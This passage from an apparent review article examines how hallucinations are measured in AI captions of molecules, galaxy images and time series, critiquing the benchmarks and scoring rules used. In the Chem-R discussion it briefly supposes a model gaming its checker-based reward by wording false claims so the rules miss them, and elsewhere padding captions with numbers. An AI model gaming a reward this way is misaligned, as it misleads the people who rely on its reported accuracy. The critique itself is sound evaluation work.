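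$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(G_i^+ \mid q_i)\,P_r(G_i^- \mid q_i)}{P_\theta(G_i^- \mid q_i)\,P_r(G_i^+ \mid q_i)}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the question, $G_i^+$ the better answer and $G_i^-$ the worse one. $P_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $P_r$ is the probability under a fixed copy from before this step. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the training. The fraction starts at 1. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the fraction rises to 4 and the loss falls.

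| Model | BLEU-2 before | BLEU-2 after | Mol-Hallu before | Mol-Hallu after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolT5 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 38.8 | 44.2 | 46.3 |

The gains in Mol-Hallu are 2.9 and 2.1 points, at most about half the gains in BLEU-2, so some of the improvement may be in phrasing rather than accuracy. But answers with more than four wrong entities also became rarer, which is more direct evidence that accuracy improved. Li and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two steps, so it's unclear how much the preference training added to masking the names.

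The choice of worse answers may limit the benefit. A random swap can produce nonsense, such as a compound isolated from "the plants pentahydroxy and benzoate", which a model can learn to avoid without using the structure. A harder example would replace one plausible plant with another, or a ketone with an aldehyde. Some of the sampled answers may also be correct, and training would still teach the model to avoid them.

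### Claims that software can recompute

Software can check many claims about a molecule's structure without a reference text. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, converts a SMILES string into a graph of atoms and bonds and calculates structural properties from it. It finds functional groups by searching the graph for patterns written in a notation called SMARTS. For the GABA ion, it can check charge, rings and phosphorus, as a chemist can by eye.

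*MolGVR* (2026) uses RDKit to check molecules that a model has generated from a description. Its rules cover these kinds of claim:

- which functional groups and elements are present
- how many there are of a given group, such as hydroxy or amino groups
- how many centres have each handedness (R or S), and how many double bonds have each geometry (E or Z)
- whether the substance is a salt, and what charge it has

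Complex families, such as steroid-like ring systems, need special rules. Identifying even simple groups depends on convention. A carboxylic acid includes an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen, so a loose pattern for "hydroxy group" would match it, but a strict one would not. Software that uses these rules and patterns cannot check claims about biological roles or natural sources.

A ring count can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the string encoding a molecule. In an example from *From Answers to States* (2026), Qwen3.5-Plus had to replace a fluorine atom with a small ring in a molecule that already had six rings. Its answer gave seven rings for the product, but RDKit counted nine because the model had reused a ring label from elsewhere in the molecule, creating unintended bonds.

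*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, is the largest test of this kind. It examined the reasoning that four models wrote before answering. A program uses fixed rules to find claims about functional groups and related structural features, then checks them with RDKit. In captioning tasks, it compares each claim with the input molecule. In other tasks, it also accepts claims that match the model's own answer. Claims that fail these checks count as fabrications.

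Even the most accurate of the four models fabricated about one claim in seven. When Chem-R, one of the four, generated molecules from captions, about 31% of its exactly correct answers still came with at least one fabricated claim. In one case, its reasoning described nitrogen atoms, but the molecule it then wrote was correct and contained none.

Li, Ren and colleagues then trained Chem-R further, using the checker to calculate the reward:

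$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{no fabrication}]\,0.4\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{h}{100}\right) + 0.2\,r_{\text{grounded}}$$

A correct answer receives 0.4 only if the checker finds no fabricated claim in the reasoning. The term $h$ is an overall hallucination score from 0 to 100. The last term rewards the model for naming groups that are present, up to five, because otherwise it could avoid errors by naming none. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, and task performance did not measurably decline.

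The same checker supplied the reward and the final score, so the improvement may be partly specific to it. A chemist confirmed that 249 of 257 extracted claims (96.9%) were real claims, but nobody measured how many the program missed. A model could lower its score by wording false claims in ways the rules don't recognise. Chem-R also began writing its complete answer during the reasoning more often, in 22% of cases instead of 14%, so it may have been choosing a molecule first and then describing it.

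*Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) also tested models, on describing the functional groups in 200 PubChem molecules. GPT-5 compared each description with a vetted list of groups. The paper's own model, EDT-Former, invented groups about half as often as strong earlier models such as Mol-LLaMA. Extracting the groups from the descriptions may require a language model, but RDKit could have checked whether most of them were present in the molecule.

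### Errors marked by chemists

Software can't check every claim, so some researchers have had experts mark the errors. For *MolErr2Fix*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of molecules from five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MolT5. Chemists then marked each error, named its type, explained it and wrote a correction. At least two chemists checked each case. In total, they marked 1,193 errors in descriptions of 525 molecules.

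| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Functional group or substituent | 26.6% |
| Class of compound | 25.4% |
| Parent compound or derivative | 18.4% |
| Number of components or length of a chain | 12.7% |
| Three-dimensional arrangement | 9.3% |
| Position of a group | 7.5% |

Software can check most functional groups, counts and three-dimensional arrangements against the molecule's structure. Classes and parent compounds are harder to check because they depend partly on naming conventions, and mistakes in these two make up 44% of the errors. Invented biological roles and natural sources have no error category of their own. Leaving out the three-dimensional arrangement doesn't count as an error, which keeps omissions separate from hallucinations.

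Some of these captions had high BLEU and ROUGE scores despite several errors, so the weakness of word overlap extends beyond the GABA example.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the errors. Grok-3 was the best at naming the types of error in a caption. It found 76.8% of them, and 58.7% of the types it named were correct. GPT-4o was very poor at recognising errors in counts and positions, with combined precision and recall scores of 12.7% for counts and 7.9% for positions. Correcting the errors was even harder, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted at most 12.5% of any model's corrections as equivalent to the chemists' versions. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

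The passages the chemists marked average 420 characters, in descriptions that average 652, so a model can get credit for locating an error without finding the wrong word. The test also uses only descriptions that contain errors, so it can't measure how often a model would flag a correct one. Anyone who wanted to use the model as an automatic checker would need to know that.

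## Checking descriptions of galaxy images

No program can settle whether a galaxy has a bar the way RDKit can count the rings in a molecule, so researchers compare a caption with what people, usually Galaxy Zoo volunteers, reported when they inspected the same image. The volunteers chose answers from fixed lists, so researchers first have to convert the model's free text into answers of the same kind.

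### Turning a caption into answers

Koblischke and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. A VLM receives a galaxy image and writes a description of up to 300 words. Its prompt does not include Galaxy Zoo's questions.
2. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, works through the questions and picks the answer that the description implies. If the description implies none, the judge picks "not stated".
3. The researchers compare each answer with the one that most volunteers chose.
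4. The score is the share of answers that match, with "not stated" counted as wrong.

*The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) also takes the most popular answer as correct, and treats its share of the votes as a measure of confidence. Koblischke and colleagues used only galaxies where that share was above 70% on every question and more than ten volunteers answered. They allowed at most five galaxies with the same set of answers, so that common types would not dominate. They then tested 14 models from OpenAI and Google on the remaining 64 images.

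GPT-4.1-mini, the model chosen for captioning, matched 50.1% of the volunteers' answers. Models such as OpenAI's o3 did better but cost more. The 50.1% figure may be slightly high because the researchers used the same 64 images to refine the prompt and choose the model. The images were also unusually clear cases.

In a separate test, o3 answered the questions directly, and a galaxy counted as correct only if every answer along its path through the question tree matched the majority. o3 got 23.6% of galaxies right, compared with 51.9% for an average volunteer and 4.1% for random answers. The volunteer figure comes from multiplying the majority's share of the votes at each step. If 90%, 80% and 75% of volunteers agreed on three questions, the result would be 54%. This assumes that agreeing with the majority on one question doesn't make a volunteer more likely to agree on the next. If it does,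 real volunteers would do better than 51.9%.

The whole-path score is much stricter than the score for single answers. A model that got 70% of answers right, with independent errors, would get all four questions on a path right only 24% of the time. So o3's 23.6% does not mean that it read galaxies worse than GPT-4.1-mini. The figure is also rough, because it represents about 15 of the 64 galaxies, and a different sample of 64 could easily have moved it by five points.

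### Omissions scored as errors

Counting "not stated" as wrong can give the same score to a caption that leaves out details and one that invents them. Suppose the volunteers described a galaxy as face-on, with two spiral arms, no bar and no sign of a merger. One model writes, "A face-on galaxy with two spiral arms." Another writes, "A face-on barred spiral galaxy with two arms, merging with a companion."

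| Question | Volunteers' answer | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, or with features or a disk? | Features or disk | Right | Right |
| Edge-on? | No | Right | Right |
| Bar? | No | Not stated | Wrong |
| Spiral arms? | Yes | Right | Right |
| How many arms? | Two | Right | Right |
| Merging? | No | Not stated | Wrong |
| **Score if "not stated" is wrong** | | **4 out of 6** | **4 out of 6** |

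The captions get the same score, although the first contains no false claim and the second contains two. Keeping three counts separates them. If $R$ answers are right, $W$ are wrong and $N$ are not stated, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R}{R+W}, \qquad \text{share answered} = \frac{R+W}{R+W+N}$$

The first caption answers 67% of the questions with 100% precision, while the second answers all of them with 67% precision. GPT-4.1-mini's 50.1% could likewise come from captions with many gaps but no wrong answers, or from captions in which half the answers were wrong. The judge already labels answers as "not stated", so reporting separate counts of correct, wrong and "not stated" answers would require no new annotation.

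The scoring also conflicts with the captioning prompt, which tells the model to mention features "if and only if they are present". The first caption follows that instruction by not mentioning a bar or a merger, and it loses a third of its marks for doing so. Koblischke and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that the question tree removes most such cases, since nobody is asked about the spiral arms of a smooth galaxy. Some remain, so it would help to divide the "not stated" answers into those where the feature is absent, which are harmless, and those where it is visible, which are omissions.

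The judge also ignores any claim that the questions don't cover. It could catch a caption that mentions a bar the galaxy doesn't have, but not a false statement about star formation or the galaxy's history. Koblischke and colleagues suggest a better test, in which experts list every notable feature of a few hundred galaxies, including rare ones such as tidal streams. Such lists would reveal more omissions. To catch invented claims, the experts would also have to check any claims not on their lists.

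### Comparing the meaning of whole texts

Zaman and colleagues avoided the questions altogether when they tested AstroLLaVA. They asked it to describe 1,770 galaxies and say what type each one was. A small language model then converted the description into a list of numbers, $a$, and did the same for the correct type and a few descriptive words, giving $b$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

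$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of two descriptions is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It gives credit for paraphrases, which word-overlap scores don't, but it reduces a whole paragraph to one number. A false sentence about a merger may hardly change that number if the rest of the paragraph describes a spiral galaxy correctly.

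Negation is another likely weakness. "A spiral galaxy with a bar" and "a spiral galaxy without a bar" are about the same subject and differ by one word, so their lists may be very similar. Koblischke and colleagues took a related precaution to improve the training of their search engine. They had a model summarise each training caption and leave out every phrase containing words such as "no" or "without".

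AstroLLaVA's score of 0.597 is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since almost any text about a galaxy will resemble the name of a galaxy type to some extent. One could compare each description with all ten type names and count how often the correct name was the closest match. That would show whether descriptions from the three models, whose scores differed by only 0.006, distinguish between the types.

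### Sorting captions into ten types

Koblischke and colleagues ran a test with a clearer baseline, using 796 galaxies from the same collection, Galaxy10 DECaLS. Models described the galaxies, and the judge assigned each description to one of ten types. The table compares the results with those of classifiers trained on labelled galaxies.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B's descriptions | 47.1% |
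| GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions | 50.8% |
| GPT-5-mini's descriptions | 56.0% |
| EfficientNet, an image network trained on labelled galaxies | 80.0% |
| A small classifier trained on Zoobot's image summaries | 89.6% |
| One of the paper's authors | 90.1% |

The author's result suggests that about 90% may be close to the limit, because some galaxies don't fit neatly into one type. One person's attempt can't establish that limit, but the images clearly contain far more information than the captions did. The trained classifiers had the advantage of labelled examples, from which they could learn the boundaries between types as well as what a galaxy looks like.

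Half the captions were sorted wrongly, but a caption can be sorted wrongly without containing a false claim. "A smooth elliptical galaxy" could describe a round galaxy, a cigar-shaped one or something in between, which are three of the ten types. The judge has to choose one, so a true but vague caption can count as an error. The models did better at separating smooth, spiral and edge-on galaxies than at making finer distinctions within those groups.

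The excess of barred spirals is more worrying, because a caption normally has to mention a bar before the judge will choose that type. Since GPT-4.1-mini also favoured barred spirals when it received no image, at least some of these bars are probably invented. Letting the judge answer "several types fit" would help separate invented bars from vague descriptions.

### Newer tests of labels

Most newer studies ask models to choose a label, which is easier to score than free text. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model*, put the questions from Galaxy Zoo's decision tree directly to three open models. With each question, they supplied the correct answers to the earlier ones, so that an early mistake could not affect later answers. They chose galaxies that covered both rare and common answers.

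| Images | Best model, Qwen3.5-9B | People | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Dawn, from the ground | 52.2% | 73.2% | 35.0% |
| Euclid, from space | 57.4% | 69.0% | 33.7% |

On the four hardest questions, which include the size of the bulge and the number of spiral arms, Qwen3.5-9B was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 21% for random choice. Classifiers trained on galaxies also do worse on such details. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), one such classifier, Zoobot, predicted the volunteers' vote shares with an average error of 4% for edge-on disks and 17% for two-armed spirals. Readers should therefore be more cautious about "three spiral arms" in a caption than about "edge-on".

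Larger versions of Qwen were no more reliable than smaller ones. Asking the model to describe the evidence in the image before answering lowered its accuracy by about four points.

A correct label can also come with a false explanation. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026) required models to give both a label and a written reason, but their main scores measure only the labels. The tasks concern active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of galaxies in which a black hole is drawing in matter. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, distinguished these from ordinary galaxies in 74.5% of 557 images, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. It also identified which of two shapes a radio source had in 84.6% of cases when using maps from a detailed survey, but every model scored below 56% with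 blurrier maps of the same sources.

An astronomer then read the reasons the models gave for 200 correct answers and found that an average of 26% were invalid. The rate ranged from about 14% for Gemini 3 Pro to 34% for Grok-4, but the 200 answers were split among six models, so each rate is based on few cases. Some models identified a peak as the wrong chemical line and still reached the right conclusion. These answers concerned spectra, which show how much light an object emits at each wavelength, so the rate for galaxy images could be quite different. But the audit shows why accurate labels aren't enough to establish that a model's descriptions are accurate.

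### A merger test with known answers

Volunteers can agree on whether a galaxy is a merger and still be wrong. In *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification*, Chiaberge, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) used 41 images of simulated galaxies, for which the true answer is known from the simulation. They counted a galaxy as a merger if it had merged within the previous 100 million years or had a close companion. By that definition, 24 were mergers and 17 were isolated.

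The researchers ran four small models with up to four prompts each, making 15 classifiers. A simple majority vote of the classifiers got 65.9% of the 41 galaxies right, and weighting the votes by each classifier's record raised that to 82.9%. Individually, the classifiers averaged only 54% accuracy on a slightly larger set that included nine fake pairs.

The weighting works by updating the odds that a galaxy is a merger. Let $r_M$ be the share of true mergers that a classifier recognises and $r_I$ the share of isolated galaxies that it recognises. A vote for "merger" multiplies the odds by

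$$\frac{r_M}{1-r_I}$$

and a vote against multiplies them by $(1-r_M)/r_I$. For one version of Gemma 4, with $r_M = 0.875$ and $r_I = 0.423$, a "merger" vote multiplies the odds by about 1.5, while a vote against divides them by 3.4. This classifier calls most galaxies mergers, so its rarer votes against carry more weight.

One version of Qwen3-VL voted "merger" for 3 of the 24 mergers and 8 of the 26 other images, giving $r_M = 0.125$ and $r_I = 0.692$. The method therefore treats its votes as evidence of the opposite, and each "merger" vote divides the odds of a merger by about 2.5. With so few images, this pattern could easily be chance.

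The same simulated galaxies supplied both the classifiers' records and the final test, which is a serious concern. Chiaberge and colleagues checked how much the results changed when they removed single galaxies, but they did not recalculate the records without those galaxies, which would be a fairer test. The formula also treats the 15 votes as independent once the true class is known, although many came from the same model with different prompts.

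The comparison with experts uses only galaxies whose combined merger probability was at least 80% or at most 20%. The models were right on 25 of 30 such galaxies, or 83.3%, close to the 85% that 14 human classifiers achieved in earlier work. However, the models confidently identified only 58.3% of the true mergers, compared with 85% for the people. The human result also came from a version of the method that estimates the classifiers' track records along with the answers, and the models' accuracy fell to 74.4% with that version. None of these differences is statistically significant in such a small sample, so the study can't rule out a substantial gap in either direction.

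The models also wrote short justifications, which nobody scored. For one merger, Gemma 4 cited "chaotic star formation patterns" and an irregular outer envelope. The prompt had listed both as signs of a merger, so the phrases may come from the instructions as much as from the image.

### Ranking galaxies by interest

A model can also help astronomers without naming or describing anything. In *Identifying Scientifically Interesting Galaxies with Vision-Language Models*, Cheng, Koblischke and Bovy (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite select the interesting images from grids of 16 Hubble images and score each selection from 1 to 5. Each image appeared in ten random grids, so its total score could reach 50.

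A set of 20,000 images included 167 that earlier work had identified as anomalies, such as gravitational lenses, in which a galaxy's gravity bends the light from a more distant object. The 2,095 images that scored at least 33 included 98.2% of these anomalies. A search for images with unusual Zoobot summaries found 85.0% of the anomalies in its top 2,000 results.

Only 7.8% of the selected images were listed as anomalies, and even that share is inflated because the researchers kept every anomaly but only a sample of the ordinary galaxies. At a more realistic rate of one anomaly in 1,200 images, they estimate the share would fall to 0.84%. The list of anomalies is incomplete, so some of the other selected images are interesting too. One image with the maximum score was a known gravitational lens that was missing from the list.

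### How flawed captions trained a useful search engine

AION-Search, the engine that Koblischke and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1-mini's captions, also ranks images. One network summarises each galaxy image as numbers, and another does the same for a one-sentence version of its caption. Training adjusts two small networks so that each image's numbers become similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. A user can then type "merging" and get the images whose numbers are closest to those of the word. It can search more than 100 million galaxies, although it was trained on captions for only about 256,000.

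To score the first ten results, the researchers calculated

$$D = \frac{2^{r_1}-1}{\log_2 2} + \frac{2^{r_2}-1}{\log_2 3} + \dots + \frac{2^{r_{10}}-1}{\log_2 11}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of result $i$. For spirals and mergers it is the share of volunteers who gave that answer, and for gravitational lenses it is 1 if the object is in an expert catalogue and 0 otherwise. The denominators grow down the list, which gives more credit to relevant results near the top. Dividing $D$ by the best possible total gives a score called nDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The table compares AION-Search with searches that look for galaxies similar to an example image.

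| Target | Share of the collection | Best search by example image | AION-Search | AION-Search, reordered by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral galaxies | 26% | 0.643 | 0.941 | 0.992 |
| Mergers | 2% | 0.384 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| Gravitational lenses | 0.1% | 0.015 | 0.173 | 0.328 |

The result for lenses is fragile because the score of 0.173 reflects only two lenses in the first ten results. The advantage for spirals and mergers is much more secure. When the researchers divided the collection into ten parts and searched each one for lenses, the average score fell to 0.058. In another test, with 200 lenses among 20,200 images, AION-Search found seven in its first 100 results, as did a search by example image. After GPT-4.1 re-examined the first 1,000 results, the number of lenses in the first 100 rose to 13.

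Captions can produce a good ranking of galaxies even when most mentions of a feature are false. Suppose 30% of galaxies have bars, and a model writes "barred" for about 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Among 1,000 galaxies, it uses the word correctly for 270 and incorrectly for 420, so about 61% of the captions that mention a bar are false. But a barred galaxy is still more likely to be called barred than an unbarred one, and a search engine that learns this difference from many captions can place barred galaxies first.

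This works only if the captions' errors don't correlate with some other visible feature, because the engine also learns consistent mistakes. Its excess of barred spirals suggests that it has learned some.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from unreliable labels. They trained an adapted version of Zoobot on Qwen3.5-9B's answers and then on volunteers' answers for 2,048 Cosmic Dawn galaxies. It reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for a version trained without Qwen's answers, although Qwen itself scored only 52.2%. Accuracy rose to 70.0% when they used Qwen to choose which galaxies' volunteer answers to train on.

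Koblischke and colleagues used AION-Search to look for stellar streams, the long trails of stars left when a large galaxy's gravity pulls a smaller companion apart. They began with the query "galaxy with stream" and noticed two promising objects in the first 100 results. They then combined images of these objects with further text queries, and used each new find to start another search. After inspecting thousands of results, they had 36 candidates.

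None of the 36 candidates matched any of the 12,718 galaxies with known streams or other tidal features in published catalogues. This supports their novelty, but the researchers note that many catalogues cover only nearby galaxies, so the overlap may be limited. Further observations are still needed to confirm the candidates.

The discoveries show that the captions helped astronomers find useful images, but they are weak evidence that the captions were true, because people inspected the results and discarded the failures, and some searches also used example images. Astronomers could check the captions directly by taking a random sample of those that mention a stream and looking for one in each image.

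## Checking descriptions of sensor readings and other time series

Checking a galaxy caption takes volunteers or an astronomer, but a few lines of code can check much of what a caption says about a time series. Whoever writes the code has to specify exactly what the caption means and how large an error to allow. The code can't check a claim about why the numbers changed if the data don't record the cause.

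Suppose a small museum had 12, 15, 14, 21 and 18 visitors on the five days from Monday to Friday.

| Claim | Verdict | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Visits averaged 16" | True | None |
| "Visits peaked at 22" | False, the maximum was 21 | Value |
| "Visits peaked on Friday" | False, the peak was on Thursday | Time |
| "Visits rose steadily" | False, they fell on Wednesday and Friday | Trend |
| "A school holiday brought in more visitors on Thursday" | Unsupported, because the series doesn't record holidays | Interpretation |

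The claims about values and times each have one right answer, but a claim about a trend can't be checked until its wording is defined. "Rose steadily" suggests that no day was lower than the one before, which is false here. "Rose overall" is fair, because the best-fit line through the five values climbs by 1.8 visitors a day. A program that compared only the first and last values, 12 and 18, would accept both phrases.

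### Two scores for the numbers in a caption

Zhou and colleagues use two scores for numbers in CaTS-Bench. The first, numeric fidelity, compares the numbers in a caption with those in the reference text, leaving out dates. Its accuracy part, $A$, measures how precise the matched numbers are, and its recall part, $R$, is the share of the reference's numbers that the caption includes. The score is a weighted harmonic combination of the two, which in its usual form is

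$$F = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.3}{A} + \dfrac{0.7}{R}}$$

The score is 0.59 with perfect accuracy and a recall of 0.5, but 0.77 with perfect recall and an accuracy of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues gave recall more weight because they think that leaving out an important figure often does more harm than a small rounding difference. This weighting may suit someone who relies on the caption to make a decision, but it makes the score a better measure of omission than of hallucination.

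The score also matches numbers without checking what they describe. A caption that said visits "began at 21 and peaked at 12" could get credit for both numbers. Because accuracy covers only the matched numbers, an extra invented number might not lower the score.

The second score, statistical accuracy, is closer to a test for hallucination. A language model extracts any mean, maximum, minimum or standard deviation that the caption states for the series. A program then compares each stated value $\hat{s}$ with the true value $s$ and accepts it if

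$$\frac{|\hat{s}-s|}{|s|} \le 0.05$$

The check doesn't penalize a caption for leaving out a statistic. Its 5% tolerance is meant to allow for rounding, but it also accepts "peaked at 22" when the true peak is 21 visitors, a 4.8% error that rounding wouldn't produce.

The tolerance depends on the size of the numbers, not how much they vary, so it can be very loose for a flat series. In one of the benchmark's examples, the death rate in Papua New Guinea stayed between 6.40 and 6.68 per 1,000 people from 2017 to 2021. These values are within 5% of each other, so a caption could swap the maximum and the minimum and still pass. Zhou and colleagues present a caption of this series as a success because its mean of 6.49 was close to the correct 6.52, but any value in the series would have passed as the mean. The same caption said the global death rate had fallen from 7.57 to 7.16, but according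 to the reference text it had risen from 7.53 to 8.57. The statistical score doesn't count this mistake because it concerns a different series.

The paper's test would also miss the serious mistake in an example that the paper presents as a failure. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA gave the mean of Malawi's agricultural productivity index as 99.88 instead of 98.93, an error of less than 1%, which the test would accept. The serious mistake, in the same sentence, was giving the country's historical mean as 94.84 instead of 61.88. This error doesn't count because the extracting model is instructed to skip historical statistics. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA had reported the correct peak, 110.47, but placed it in 2014 instead of 2017. Scoring only the value of the maximum would give that answer full credit.

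Measuring errors against the range of the series would fix part of the problem. The museum's figures have a range of 9, so a 5% tolerance would allow an error of up to 0.45, and "22" would fail. Errors in timing and trend need separate checks.

### What the models get right

The table lists some of the scores measured against the reference texts that people rewrote. GPT-4o is from 2024, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in the paper, are from late 2025.

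| Model | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Numeric fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVL | 49.6% | 78.8% | 60.1% | 0.544 |
| QwenVL, writing code | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.820 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.783 |

The maximum is easier to report than the mean because a model can copy it from the prompt, while the mean depends on every value. These figures are averages over ten fields, and in seven of those the typical series has fewer than 12 values. On COVID-19 series, which average 72 values, GPT-4o always gave a mean but was right only 53.7% of the time. Length can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o scored 92.8% on crime series, which are slightly longer. Case counts can vary by large factors, so misjudging a few high values may be enough to make the mean wrong.

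Running code removes most of these errors. Zhou and colleagues asked QwenVL to write a Python program that would calculate the statistics and return a caption. About 90% of the programs ran on the first attempt, and the researchers had the model rewrite the others until they worked. Accuracy on the mean was 98.5%, up from 49.6% when a model wrote captions directly. However, the code-writing model had 32 billion parameters and the other had 7 billion, so model size may explain part of the gain. The COVID-19 series provide better evidence, since the code-writing model stated the correct mean in 84% of those captions and beat GPT-4o by 30 points.

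A caption can still be wrong when the model uses code to write it. The model has to copy the series into the program, and if it drops a value, the program will calculate an exact answer for the wrong series. The model also writes the caption's sentences as part of the program, before anything has been calculated, so a false phrase such as "rose steadily" can appear beside a correct mean unless the program also tests the trend.

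Standard deviations appear to be much harder, with GPT-5.1 scoring 52.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 71.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably judge how spread out a series is. But at least some of the failures probably come from the scoring. In their detailed results for four models, every model, including the one that ran code, scored exactly zero on agriculture, diet and Walmart sales. Missing ground truth would explain these zeros better than four separate failures.

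The standard deviation also has two standard formulas, one dividing by the number of values and the other by one less. For the museum they give 3.16 and 3.54, which are more than 5% apart, so a test based on one would reject a result from the other. The gap exceeds 5% for any series of ten or fewer values. The code-writing model scored 96.1% on crime series, which have about 77 values each, but 3.3% on demographic series, which have about five. A mismatch between the two formulas would produce this pattern.

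### Finding the value at a given time

Zhou and colleagues tested time errors separately, with multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model is given 62 hourly readings, starting at 22:00 on 12 July, and must find the reading at 15:00 the next day. It has to work out that this is 17 hours later and count to the eighteenth value, 17.71. The wrong options are readings from nearby hours, so knowing the approximate level doesn't help.

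On long series, models chose the correct one of four options about 20–35% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. For most models, accuracy fell as the requested time moved further from the start. Models did better on series of only six values. The benchmark over-represents questions that one open model had answered wrongly, so it is harder than a random set would be. Still, the task only requires subtracting and then finding the right place in a list, which a short program can do without error.

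These mistakes would often pass the 5% test. Two of the three wrong options in the example, 17.98 and 18.16, are within 5% of the right answer. If a caption gave either as the reading at 15:00, a tolerance meant for rounding would accept it even though the model had looked up the wrong hour.

### Calculating the facts before writing

Feng and colleagues use code to calculate the facts, so a language model only has to put them into words. Their program can calculate 169 statistics, from the median of a single series to the delay between two related ones, and it skips any that a series is too short or simple to support.

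Recordings with many channels contain too many pairs of channels to describe. For these, the program uses principal component analysis to find a few shared patterns that account for most of the variation, then describes how each channel relates to those patterns. It keeps at most ten patterns, so fifty channels need at most 500 comparisons instead of 1,225, and the text can summarise the results.

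The researchers used these texts to train CGTime, a model with four billion parameters. CGTime receives the series and an instruction, but not the calculated statistics, so it has to learn to estimate them. In the last stage of training, it writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For most statistics, the score of a stated value is

$$s = \exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

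where $e$ is the error and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the credit falls. The error is relative for quantities without a fixed limit, such as a standard deviation, and absolute for quantities such as correlations, which can't go beyond 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the width used for standard deviations when testing, an error of 5% scores 0.88, one of 10% scores 0.61 and one of 20% scores 0.14. "Peaked at 22" would score 0.89 at that width. Unlike a pass mark of 5%, this score gives the model a reason to prefer 21.

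A rule-based program scores a caption by identifying each number and the statistic it describes, and treating each pair as a claim. Precision is the average score of these claims. Recall is the number of claims that score above a threshold, divided by the number of available statistics or by seven, whichever is smaller. The reward combines precision and recall and adds a bonus for including more numbers. Without some reward for coverage, a model could score well by stating one easy fact, but the bonus might encourage it to pad a caption with numbers.

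Feng and colleagues then asked CGTime and other models 2,000 questions, each about one statistic of one recording. The table shows the average scores, where 1 means every answer was exact.

| Type of statistic | Questions | CGTime | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level or spread of one series, such as its maximum | 301 | 0.137 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Pattern in one series, such as its trend or number of peaks | 699 | 0.359 | 0.154 | 0.136 |
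| Relations among several series | 1,000 | 0.283 | 0.203 | 0.173 |

The paper emphasises the last row, where CGTime leads by a statistically significant margin, but all three scores in that row are low. CGTime's answers were within 25% of the true value 32.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for GPT-5.4-nano and 22.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The two OpenAI models are small and cheap, GPT-5.4-nano ran with its reasoning switched off, and none of the models could run code. The test therefore measures how well a model can estimate statistics by reading alone. A system that ran Feng and colleagues' program would get almost every answer right.

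CGTime did much worse than the OpenAI models on the simplest questions, which asked for maximums, minimums and typical values. The OpenAI models received the digits as text and could copy a maximum, while CGTime had to recover it from an encoder's summary. Feng and colleagues think this difference may contribute to the gap, but they haven't tested it. Getting these values wrong is a serious weakness for captions, because readers often want the highest and lowest values first.

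On captions, CGTime had a precision of 0.399 and a recall of 0.186, compared with 0.270 and 0.097 for GPT-5.4-nano. Calculated labels seem to account for much of CGTime's lead. In versions trained without an outside set of questions, precision fell from 0.383 to 0.121 when the researchers replaced the calculated labels with GPT-5-nano's own readings of the series. The two versions also had different prompts in the last stage of training, which may explain part of the drop.

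CGTime also writes out its working, which can look more reliable than it is. For one question, it had to find the average correlation between five channels and their main shared pattern. It had no calculator, so it estimated the correlations as 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.95, then correctly averaged them to 0.958. The true values were 0.83, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.85, with an average of 0.907.

A score based on numbers also misses wrong conclusions expressed in words. For another five-channel series, CGTime described a stable system in which the channels moved together, while GPT-5.4-nano warned of a "moderately high risk of structural change". According to Feng and colleagues, CGTime's description is correct. GPT-5.4-nano's error is more important than a slightly wrong average, but the program that extracts numbers would miss it because the phrase contains none.

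### From movements to activities

Many captions of sensor data describe more than calculated statistics. In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) generated captions for 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people wearing sensors. The captions were written at three levels, covering the signal's statistics, structure and meaning. Code can check the statistics and much of the structure, but checking the meaning requires a record of what the person was doing.

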